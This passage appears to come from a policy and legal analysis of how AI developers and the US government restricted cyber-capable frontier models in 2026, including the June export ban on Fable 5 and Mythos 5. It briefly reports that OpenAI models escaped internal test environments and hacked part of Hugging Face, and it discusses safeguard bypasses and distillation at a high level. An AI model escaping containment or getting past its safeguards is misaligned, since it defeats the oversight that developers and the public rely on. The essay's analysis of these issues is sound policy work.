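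An obvious weakness of the two-version design is that everybody can already reach the strong model through the public version, with only safeguards in between. A sufficiently broad bypass would therefore give an attacker much of what vetting is supposed to protect. Anthropic distinguishes minor bypasses, narrow harmful ones and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. At the end of June it knew of no universal bypass for Fable 5, but it thinks making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

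### Does vetting keep attackers out?

Vetting easily meets the minimum standard for suitability, because it stops some people who would misuse the model. A petty criminal is unlikely to have a registered testing firm and certified staff, but a foreign intelligence service could set up such a firm and wait a year, or steal an approved user's login, which would be cheaper. The security rules deal mainly with login theft. Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins for its two higher tiers and will extend this to Defense Access on 15 December. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

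There is little evidence on how well this vetting works. Organisations self-attest to many of the controls Anthropic requires, and neither company's description of its programme gives the number of impostors caught or approved accounts closed for abuse. A European government defending the same scheme would have to produce such figures.

Attackers can also do without the reserved tier. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used a commercially available model in late 2025 to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. The group added its own scaffolding, software that directs a model through a long task. Vetting therefore restricts access only to the reserved models' additional capability, which looks large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major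 advance in exploit development. Shao reports that researchers using GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for more than five times as many Linux flaws as a July study did with GPT-5.6 Sol.

The advantage does not last long. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. The UK government's estimate of how far open models lag implies a similar or earlier date. Each new model brings a new period of advantage, but a rule that still reserved Mythos Preview for vetted users in late 2027 would probably fail the suitability test.

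How defenders use those months matters more than the exact number. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on open-source projects, where the model rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. Anthropic reported that 90.6% of those were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

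Finding a flaw doesn't make the public safer until somebody fixes it, and Anthropic says that checking, disclosing and patching have become the bottleneck. OpenAI seems to have done better on this with its November results. CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reports that owners had patched all the flaws OpenAI announced, including 948 for which it had built Linux exploits. If patching across the industry took longer than the gap between models, the reserved period would achieve much less.

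### Would something milder work as well?

The most obvious alternative to reserving a model for vetted users is releasing it to everyone with strong classifiers. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, nobody had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level capabilities. A week later it released Fable 5. Once the safeguards existed, a total restriction was hard to justify, and only versions with lighter safeguards still needed to be restricted. However, relying on classifiers alone is no less restrictive for defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes defenders who met high refusal rates across frontier models. Without a vetted tier, they would have no alternative.

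With monitoring, anyone could start work, and the company would cut off those who abuse the service. EU law allows prior authorisation only where stepping in later would come too late, and that depends on the task. Someone who misuses help with malware analysis can probably do limited damage before a reviewer notices, but someone who has obtained a working exploit for a power grid can still use it after the company closes the account. This supports a graded scheme with light entry conditions for defensive work, which is roughly what both companies have built.

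Anthropic's Defense Access comes close to relying on identity checks alone. An individual researcher can get it with an ID document, a description of the work and some account security, and the target for a decision is two days. People who have given their real names have more to lose from committing a crime, but a photo ID does not prove good intentions. Identity checks alone are probably not enough for offensive work.

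Limits on use are the most promising alternative because they can help firms that would never pass the vetting. Anthropic's code-scanning product, Claude Security, now runs on Mythos 5.2. Approved security firms can also apply to use the model for clients who receive only finished reports. OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services built on its cyber models. A scanner still needs a check on who owns the code, since an attacker could submit someone else's open-source project and read the results. With that check, a customer could get much of the defensive benefit without direct access to the model.

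Anthropic's rule that only organisations may apply for Red Team Access would be the hardest part to defend. It excludes even an independent researcher with a long public record of finding flaws. OpenAI offers both of its tiers to individuals, which suggests that a milder rule is workable. Anthropic could reply that an organisation can run background checks, control its devices and supervise its staff, and that a person working alone can't do this convincingly. That is a fair point, but it is a better argument for placing extra conditions on individuals than for excluding them all.

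### Who bears the burden?

Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber capabilities. Even if only 200,000 do, the 200 or so with access through Anthropic in June would be one in a thousand, and OpenAI's 2,000 would be one in a hundred. Those without access can still use the public models to review code and patch known problems, so they lose only part of the benefit.

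The conditions are harder for small firms to meet. To get Red Team Access, a testing company needs a recognised accreditation or listing, or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Without one of these, it must have been in business for a year, employ at least two certified testers and show recent client work. Either way, it also needs background checks and company devices. A large bank's own testing team already meets most of the equivalent requirements, while a two-person firm in its first year can qualify only if it already has an accreditation, listing or recent credit. Firms with access can also win clients from firms without it, which is presumably part of why so many lobbied for it.

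Countries with small populations had little chance of qualifying under the Glasswing criterion. An attack on the hospital system of a country of five million people would be a national disaster but would affect far fewer than 100 million people. Prioritizing widely used software makes sense when places are scarce, since fixing it also protects people in small countries, but this doesn't help secure software that only those countries use. Access can also depend on politics. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency was cut off in June while early testers such as Cisco kept their access.

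RUSI expects countries that cannot rely on American models to turn to open-weight ones, often Chinese, and notes that Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen. This harms security as well as fairness, because the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor it for misuse. Funding only partly helps. OpenAI has committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, but it is starting with the United States, and a subsidy doesn't help anyone who fails the vetting.

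Approved users give up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. A security researcher's prompts may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, so the stored data would be valuable to a thief. Large customers with an existing exemption can avoid retention, but most individuals can't.

A dispute in October showed how easily users can lose trust. OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing. Members feared that they were training a competitor. Fouad Matin, a safety lead at OpenAI, said that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse, according to CyberScoop. A government scheme would need a law that limits the use of such data to preventing abuse.

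The burden on users has to be weighed against the protection gained from thousands of flaws that have been or could be fixed in software that nearly everyone uses, including people who will never apply for access. If vetting delays attackers by even a few months and maintainers use that time, the benefit of restricting exploit development and attacks on critical systems probably outweighs the burden. For defensive tasks, the balance favours admitting almost everyone who will give a name and secure an account. Long waits would weaken the case for vetting, because a delay of several months would use up most of the period in which access is useful. Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications in two weeks but says that reviews are taking longer because of high demand.

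### Access for outside evaluators

Independent evaluators test whether a model is as dangerous, or as safe, as its developer says. When a developer releases one version to the public and reserves another with fewer filters for vetted users, evaluators need access to both. Testing the public version shows how well the filters work, and testing the reserved version shows what the model can do with fewer of them. Evaluators also need enough information to interpret the results.

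The programmes for defenders don't suit evaluators well, because evaluators study the model itself, while Anthropic's standard approval covers security work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug hunting. Anthropic has given government testers access to Fable's safeguards and invited outsiders to report bypasses through a reward platform. In June it named safety testers among its priorities for future access.

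RUSI finds no shared understanding of what sufficient access means. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for "appropriate access" without defining it. The European AI Office can legally demand access and appoint independent experts, but companies are reluctant to give a regulator access. Some security researchers say they don't know what kind of access a company has given them, so they can't tell whether a weak result comes from the model or the filters around it. RUSI's researchers have worked on a matrix that matches levels of access to risks and security controls.

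This gap is serious for a proportionality review because a court asking whether a model is too dangerous for general release would have to rely on the company that built it. That company may profit from a reputation for dangerous capability and from scarce access.

### Keeping a model inside the company

In the narrowest tier, only the developer's own staff have access. Axios reports that in August OpenAI delayed releasing its Astra model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. The company later released it with safeguards and has begun offering it to more defenders. A delay like this is easy to justify because it lasts only as long as the work on safeguards.

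A lasting restriction to internal use is harder to judge, because its suitability depends on the danger. It works very well against criminals who would misuse the model as customers, but does much less if the model itself acts against instructions, which it can do without being released. During the summer, for example, OpenAI's models escaped internal test environments and hacked into part of Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and code.

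If the worry is misuse, a government has a milder option than restricting a model to internal use. Anthropic showed with Mythos Preview that a company can give a few dozen defenders access without opening the model to everyone. If the worry is losing control of the model, adding users increases the risk, and the relevant alternatives are better containment or not having the model at all. Internal-only use also burdens people outside the company, which can keep using the model to speed up its own research while competitors, defenders and evaluators have nothing comparable. The public may not even know what the model can do. A government that ordered internal-only use would therefore need to give at least evaluators access and set a date to review the order.

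### What can a refused applicant do?

RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are refused access. The companies set the tiers, and the US government takes part in reviews for Anthropic's highest one. Anthropic now publishes detailed criteria, a clear improvement on Glasswing's selection of partners. OpenAI's criteria in June were vaguer and included an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. OpenAI did at least warn that buying a contract did not guarantee access to its specialised cyber model.

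The weak point is recourse for refused applicants. Applicants Anthropic refuses may reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, but the company describes no appeal. EU case law would not accept this from a state, but the proportionality principle does not require a private company to give applicants a remedy, except in rare cases such as *Bosman*.

EU competition law forbids a dominant company to abuse its position, and refusing to supply can be an abuse. In *Bronner* (1998), a newspaper publisher wanted to use a rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that refusing access would be an abuse only if the service was indispensable, the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, and there was no objective justification for refusing. A security firm that Anthropic turns away can try OpenAI or Google, so its claim would probably fail.

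In 2025 the Court relaxed the indispensability requirement for platforms that a dominant company has opened to outsiders. The case concerned a car-charging app that Google kept off Android Auto. The company may still refuse if letting an app in would endanger the platform's security. The best complaint might come from a firm that sells code scanning that competes with Claude Security and can show that Anthropic treats it worse than similar applicants. The firm would first have to prove that Anthropic is dominant.

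Contract law mainly helps users who already have access, because an applicant who never had a contract has nothing to enforce. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. Some national laws restrict such terms even between businesses. German courts, for example, can strike down standard terms that put the other side at an unreasonable disadvantage.

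Equal treatment law covers only some kinds of exclusion. EU rules prohibit companies from refusing customers because of their race or ethnic origin. Without an objective reason, companies also can't refuse customers in other member states because of their nationality or residence. A company that admitted French testers but excluded equally qualified Romanian ones would have to justify the difference, but these rules would not help a firm in Nairobi.

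RUSI proposes that companies and governments agree on minimum disclosure rules now, including published criteria for trusted status, and leave formal standards for later. Applicants could then compare decisions across companies. But competitors who jointly decide whom to shut out may breach the EU's ban on anti-competitive agreements, so a shared standard would need open criteria, and each company would still have to decide on each applicant independently.

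## Was the June 2026 ban on foreign nationals proportionate?

The ban was probably disproportionate. The US government could have justified a short emergency pause on Fable 5 while it examined a reported way around the model's safeguards. Instead, its order excluded people by citizenship and residence status, which had little to do with that problem. European proportionality law does not bind the US, but applying it shows which parts of the order the evidence supported.

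### Eighteen days in June

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Within two days researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the government learned of the finding almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not just Anthropic's.

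Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that Thursday evening and Friday morning. On Friday 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 pm they gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm. It required Anthropic, until further notice, to obtain an individual licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in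 real time, so by about 10 pm it had switched both off for everyone.

The government lifted the ban in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable 5 stayed restricted until 30 June, when Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and it returned worldwide on 1 July. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its promises, which include reporting security risks and agreeing release protocols with the government.

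### What law did the order rest on?

A European court would first ask for a basis in law. Lutnick relied on the Export Administration Regulations, under which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls what American companies may send abroad. BIS usually publishes its controls, but it can also send one company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for something the company could previously export freely. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, but nobody had used one against every foreigner in the world before.

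One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 744.22 of the regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give such a finding some factual support, but calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds, regardless of country or use, unprecedented. The provision supports keeping Mythos 5 from a Russian spy agency, but it is a poor reason to keep the model from a Canadian programmer.

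The other provision, section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that a neighbouring paragraph of the statute requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, partly answered them at a hearing in July. He said that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, because an "is informed" letter does not need the sign-off from other departments that licence decisions do (S&P Global (2026)).

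Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* (2026) that nobody could have planned for the order. Frazier points out that the public learned of it from Anthropic and that no published rule had warned AI companies that such a step was possible. EU case law on prior authorisation similarly requires that firms know the criteria beforehand. A secret letter to one company can't meet that requirement, though a state facing an emergency might get some leeway for the first few days.

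### Is using a model remotely an export?

Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore barred a German engineer on a work visa from using Fable 5, but not a German colleague with a green card. The rule makes sense when an employer hands over blueprints, because the recipient can take the knowledge home, but it is much less clear what knowledge a person takes home after chatting with Fable 5.

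Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes between the model's weights, its outputs and access to the running model. Export law fits the weights best because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would affect only employees. Outputs might be covered if they contained information needed to build or use something already controlled, such as equipment for cyberattacks. But according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick's letter named the two models rather than particular outputs, and identified no controlled items that the outputs would help produce.

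That leaves access, where past practice weakens the government's case. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions were still on the bureau's website in June. BIS also explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access and would hardly be needed if BIS already had that power.

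Commerce could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities without ever touching the weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories of doing this to Claude. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* answers this argument by comparing distillation to the reconstruction of ordinary software. Engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code, which people write, from object code, which machines run, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make offering a chat service one either.

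Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, before the text of the letter became public. After its publication, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's assessment seems more accurate. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls fit this case so awkwardly because lawmakers designed them for things that cross borders, and here only access to a capability did.

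Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the US government over the ban in federal court in Washington on 23 June. The company depended on Anthropic's models and had developers in Canada, and it called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises its claim that the order exceeded the government's powers under export, emergency-powers and administrative law. Legion also argued that the models fall under a statutory protection for "informational materials", which keeps sanctions from restricting the flow of books, films and similar works.

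The government never had to defend the order in court. Legion dropped its suit once Anthropic had restored access, according to Legion's lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. An agency can therefore impose an order like this one and withdraw it after a few weeks without a court deciding whether it was legal.

### What was the ban for?

Proportionality can't be judged until the aim is clear, and Lutnick's letter did not state one. The provisions he cited suggest that he wanted to keep the models from hostile intelligence services. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave a different account on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*, he said that the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the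 model, and that it wanted to lift the restriction once the flaw was fixed. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of "the risks of the dissemination of the model".

The choice of aim matters because nationality is relevant to espionage but nearly irrelevant to a flaw in a filter. A technique for getting past Fable's safeguards works equally well for US citizens and foreign nationals.

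Some commentators suspected that the June order was retaliation against Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. EU courts annul a measure if an authority used its power for a purpose other than the one the law gives it, but they demand strong evidence. A celebratory post by the head of another department would probably not be enough.

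### Did the ban contribute to its aim?

The order easily meets the suitability requirement, which is undemanding. Anthropic already kept the models from adversary countries, and extending the ban to the rest of the world would also stop an adversary's agent from using an account in a country such as Cyprus. The consistency requirement is harder to meet. If other models offered the same dangerous help to the same people, banning only two models made little sense.

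According to Amazon's report, Fable 5 had identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic found in tests that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. On these results, the reported technique added no marginal risk, meaning no risk beyond what existing tools already made possible.

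Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it had recently filed to sell shares to the public, and its announcement omits how often each model succeeded. But its account has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. The other models were also on the market, so Amazon or the government could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler named the same centre when Congress asked who in the department assesses such risks. A public statement from the centre would be stronger evidence than Anthropic's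 summary.

An administration official told Axios that the government singled out Anthropic because no other model had passed the bar that Mythos set. That is a sensible distinction, but it doesn't fit the evidence that prompted the order. If the danger lay in what Amazon had extracted, several other models posed it too, and the government left them alone. Amazon's report did not show that anyone had reached the abilities that only Mythos-class models have. The official would have to argue that a small gap in the safeguards made a larger one likely.

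The order also looks inconsistent when one sorts users by nationality and by risk.

| | Likely to misuse the model | Unlikely to misuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign person | Caught as intended: an intelligence officer with an ordinary account | Hit wrongly: Legion's developers in Canada, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's foreign staff |
| US citizen or permanent resident | Missed: an American criminal, or an American who sells access to a foreign service | Spared on paper: everybody else in the country |

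It was particularly perverse for the order to cut off the UK institute, which was testing the models at the time. Anthropic then switched everything off, which changed the bottom row of the table. The shutdown stopped the American criminal as well, but it also cut off every harmless user in the country. So the ban was effective against the reported bypass only because Anthropic could not carry it out as written.

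### Would a milder measure have worked?

The parties eventually chose the obvious remedy, a better classifier. Anthropic trained one that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier did not exist on 12 June, so the ban may have been necessary that evening, but any need for it ended when the classifier was ready.

Some measure was needed until the flaw was fixed, and the best candidate is a suspension of Fable 5 for all users. It would have stopped the reported bypass as well as the ban did, and Fable's users would have been no worse off, since they lost the model anyway. It would not have affected the Glasswing partners, whose Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards to bypass. It would also have spared Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company may have needed to repair the flaw, as Rozenshtein warned at the time. Lutnick exempted those employees two weeks later.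 If the aim was to close the bypass, the ban therefore fails the necessity step, because an equally effective measure would have restricted fewer people.

Export law probably explains why Commerce did not choose a suspension. BIS controls exports, so an order under its regulations has to refer to foreign countries or foreign persons, and no statute clearly lets the department pull an AI service from the domestic market. The choice is understandable, but it would not persuade a European court, because a gap in the law does not make foreigners more dangerous, and parliament should fill it by legislating.

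If the aim was to keep the models from hostile intelligence services, the ban should be compared with other measures. A block on named countries was already in place, and blocks on named users had worked too. Herrera and Nolan report that the government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company some weeks before the ban, and that a source close to Anthropic said it quickly did so. The government had also approved a list of 111 organisations for the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, which damaged trust. Suspending the additions until officials had checked them would have addressed that complaint without affecting the organisations the government had already vetted.

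Lists stop only users who are already suspected. An unknown agent with a respectable employer in an allied country gets through. A worldwide ban is more effective against that agent, so a strict reading of necessity does not rule it out, and a government that wants no leakage at all can always argue that a list is not good enough. But the ban also had a large gap, because the text of the order did not stop the same agent from using a citizen's account in the United States.

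A notice period would have helped Americans above all. With a few days' warning, Anthropic might have found a way to sort its users by nationality. HSF Kramer (2026) reports that the company later changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. The government could have given Anthropic notice in confidence, so it need not have alerted any attacker. But the bypass would have stayed open for those days. Notice therefore suits the long-term aim of keeping out foreign services better than it suits an urgent repair.

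### The government's side

Officials would say that the decision looks easy only in hindsight. On the evening of 11 June they received a warning from a company that has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and so had no incentive to exaggerate, and more calls followed. The model was related to one that Anthropic describes as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch. Courts judge a decision by what the authority could have known at the time, and six hours of testing by Anthropic's engineers would not have settled much.

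Officials also say they tried a milder option first. A Lawfare commentary that faults Anthropic for brushing off the government's concerns cites an official who said the administration had asked for a delay before the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. Both accounts may be partly true, since the discussions involved several agencies and many phone calls. If Anthropic did refuse a voluntary pause, the government was entitled to issue a binding order, but that order still had to be proportionate.

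Uncertainty is the best argument for acting at once. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that universal bypasses would probably be found eventually. Outsiders found a small hole within two days of launch, so it was reasonable to ask whether a bigger one would soon follow. This argument covers Fable 5, but only for a short time. By 15 June Anthropic's technical staff were meeting Commerce Department officials, and from then on each day without a new discovery weakened the fear of a bigger hole.

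The risk of distillation is the government's only good reason for treating foreigners differently. A foreign laboratory that copies Fable's abilities through mass queries keeps them even if Fable is later patched. American companies can distil models too, but they are subject to American courts. However, distillation takes enormous numbers of queries, so a company can look for it in traffic patterns and limit volume without checking users' nationality. Fable 5 already had such a defence at launch. Hawley's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* reports that the model's safeguards sent some distillation requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. A ban meant to stop copying should also have covered rival American models that are worth copying.

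The quick reversal also counts in the government's favour. The government restored access for some users after 14 days and for everyone after 18, far faster than any court would have managed. But Lutnick had written "until further notice", with no review date and no conditions for lifting the order, so nobody affected could plan around an 18-day interruption. The representatives who wrote to him asked for the criteria for lifting it.

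### Weighing the burden

Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5. Most lost little, because Anthropic's other models and its rivals' models stayed available. The people who lost the most were those for whom the difference between the models mattered, such as the partners who had been using Mythos 5 to find flaws in their own software. Baran reports that more than 100 security researchers publicly objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work.

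Suppose, hypothetically, that 200 million people each lost the equivalent of 10 cents a day for 18 days, or $360 million in total, and that the attack officials feared would have cost $10 billion. The ban's benefits would then match its costs if it lowered the chance of that attack by 3.6 percentage points. A reduction that large is believable if a hostile service had a universal bypass, but the reduction is close to zero if the technique gave users nothing they could not get from Haiku 4.5. The ban should also be compared with the mildest measure that would have worked, so the relevant benefit is the protection it added beyond suspending Fable 5 alone.

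Some burdens outlast the 18 days, such as the new classifier's extra false alarms. Companies that build on American models have also learned that the models can become unavailable in an evening, and developers have learned how Washington can react. One person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler seems to count this as a gain, since he told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's spread if they stay out of the government's voluntary review scheme. If the purpose was to get companies to cooperate, a court would ask why the public had to bear the burden.

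Courts often review national security claims lightly, and under light review the first few days of the Fable 5 ban would probably survive. Officials had a credible warning, and a court would not second-guess their fear of a larger bypass. The ban on Mythos 5 for partners the government had already approved looks indefensible even under light review, unless there is secret evidence against those partners. Under strict review, little of the order would survive the necessity step.

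### Chips in November

Five months later the same bureau issued a rule on remote access that avoids most of these faults. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026 and concerns data centres that rent out advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as stopping companies from getting around limits on American technology by using it remotely in data centres in third countries.

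Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the details of the rule. An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the bureau's measure of chip power, which is equal to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and the public has 60 days to comment.

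The November rule depends on where a company has its headquarters and how much computing power it uses, so it does not affect a Chinese engineer who works for a French firm, or a small Chinese company that rents a few dozen chips. It is public and names the countries it covers. It controls chips, which physically cross borders, so it does not rely on the theory that remote use is itself an export.

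The rule is imprecise. It catches a Chinese hospital group with a large computing budget, while a state-backed buyer can try to evade it by hiding its ownership or spreading its orders over unconnected data centres. The comment period runs after the rule has taken effect, and Morrison Foerster considers some of the bureau's claims about past deals contestable. Even so, a reviewer could test each part of the rule against a stated aim, which was almost impossible with Lutnick's June letter. The rule also deletes the never-enforced control category for AI model weights, so in another case like Fable the government will have no listed control to use and may well issue another letter.

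### Would European equal-treatment law accept nationality as a criterion?

Equal treatment is a separate question from proportionality, though judges often answer both with the same facts. If an EU member state had issued the June order, its treatment of other EU citizens would be the easiest part to attack. EU law forbids nationality discrimination between them, and the Court of Justice applied that rule to crime prevention in *Huber* (2008). Germany kept a central register of foreign residents, with no equivalent for Germans, and used it partly to fight crime. Heinz Huber, an Austrian living in Germany, wanted his data deleted. The Court held that fighting crime means pursuing offenders whatever their nationality, so Germany could not use a register of other EU citizens for that purpose. The same reasoning applies directly to a technique that any user can exploit.

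People from outside the EU have weaker protection. In *Vatsouras* (2009) the Court held that the treaty's ban on nationality discrimination does not cover differences in treatment between EU citizens and everyone else. A Canadian developer in Vienna could still invoke the Charter's general guarantee of equality before the law, and perhaps the European Convention on Human Rights. Since *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996) the Strasbourg court has required very weighty reasons when a state treats people differently solely because of nationality. But the Convention's main equality clause applies only in connection with another Convention right, so the developer would first have to link the loss of Fable 5 to a right such as the freedom to receive information.

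The most instructive precedent is British. After the attacks of September 2001, Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them, while British suspects stayed free. The House of Lords ruled in 2004 that the scheme was disproportionate and discriminatory. The judges reasoned that if the state could handle dangerous British suspects without locking them up, it had not shown that it needed to lock up the foreign ones. The European Court of Human Rights agreed in 2009. Losing a chatbot for 18 days is trivial next to prison, and a court would look less closely, but the government would still have to explain why monitoring and account bans were apparently good enough for Americans who might abuse Fable 5 but not for Canadians.

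Nationality can be a legitimate indicator of risk. Some states can force their citizens abroad to help the intelligence services, for example by threatening relatives at home, and a government with evidence of this could justify extra checks on those citizens before giving them access to a model like Mythos 5. The reasoning in the *Elisa Eesti* opinion is similar, moving from the hostile state to the particular actor to the particular use. The June order did not follow such reasoning, because it treated a Norwegian and a North Korean alike.

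The European Commission's complaint was narrower than the case law. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier as saying that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". An order limited to citizens of hostile countries would meet that objection, but it would still shut out a Russian dissident in Berlin who wants to find the security flaws in her own website before the Russian government does.

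## Do compute and capability thresholds catch the right models?

The compute thresholds in American state law have missed some of the most capable models of 2026, and they will miss more as developers learn to train with less compute. Capability thresholds target the danger itself, but the tests behind them are slow and noisy, and the developer often runs them. These faults are tolerable if crossing a threshold only means that a company must test its model and publish a report, but they are much harder to accept if it means that people lose access.

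The June order named two models, so its drafters didn't need to define a category. A law that covers future models needs a general rule for deciding which ones it applies to.

### Why lawmakers count operations

A developer has to book its chips in advance, so it knows a model's approximate training compute before the run starts. It learns only later what the model can do.

Counting operations also exempts almost everybody from the law. If an Nvidia H100 chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million. A university department is unlikely to spend either sum on one model.

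California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the California Department of Technology to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, but outsiders can hardly verify whether a model crosses it, because AI companies usually keep their compute figures secret from competitors. On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A regulator without the power to inspect training records could easily have made the same mistake.

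### The legal lines

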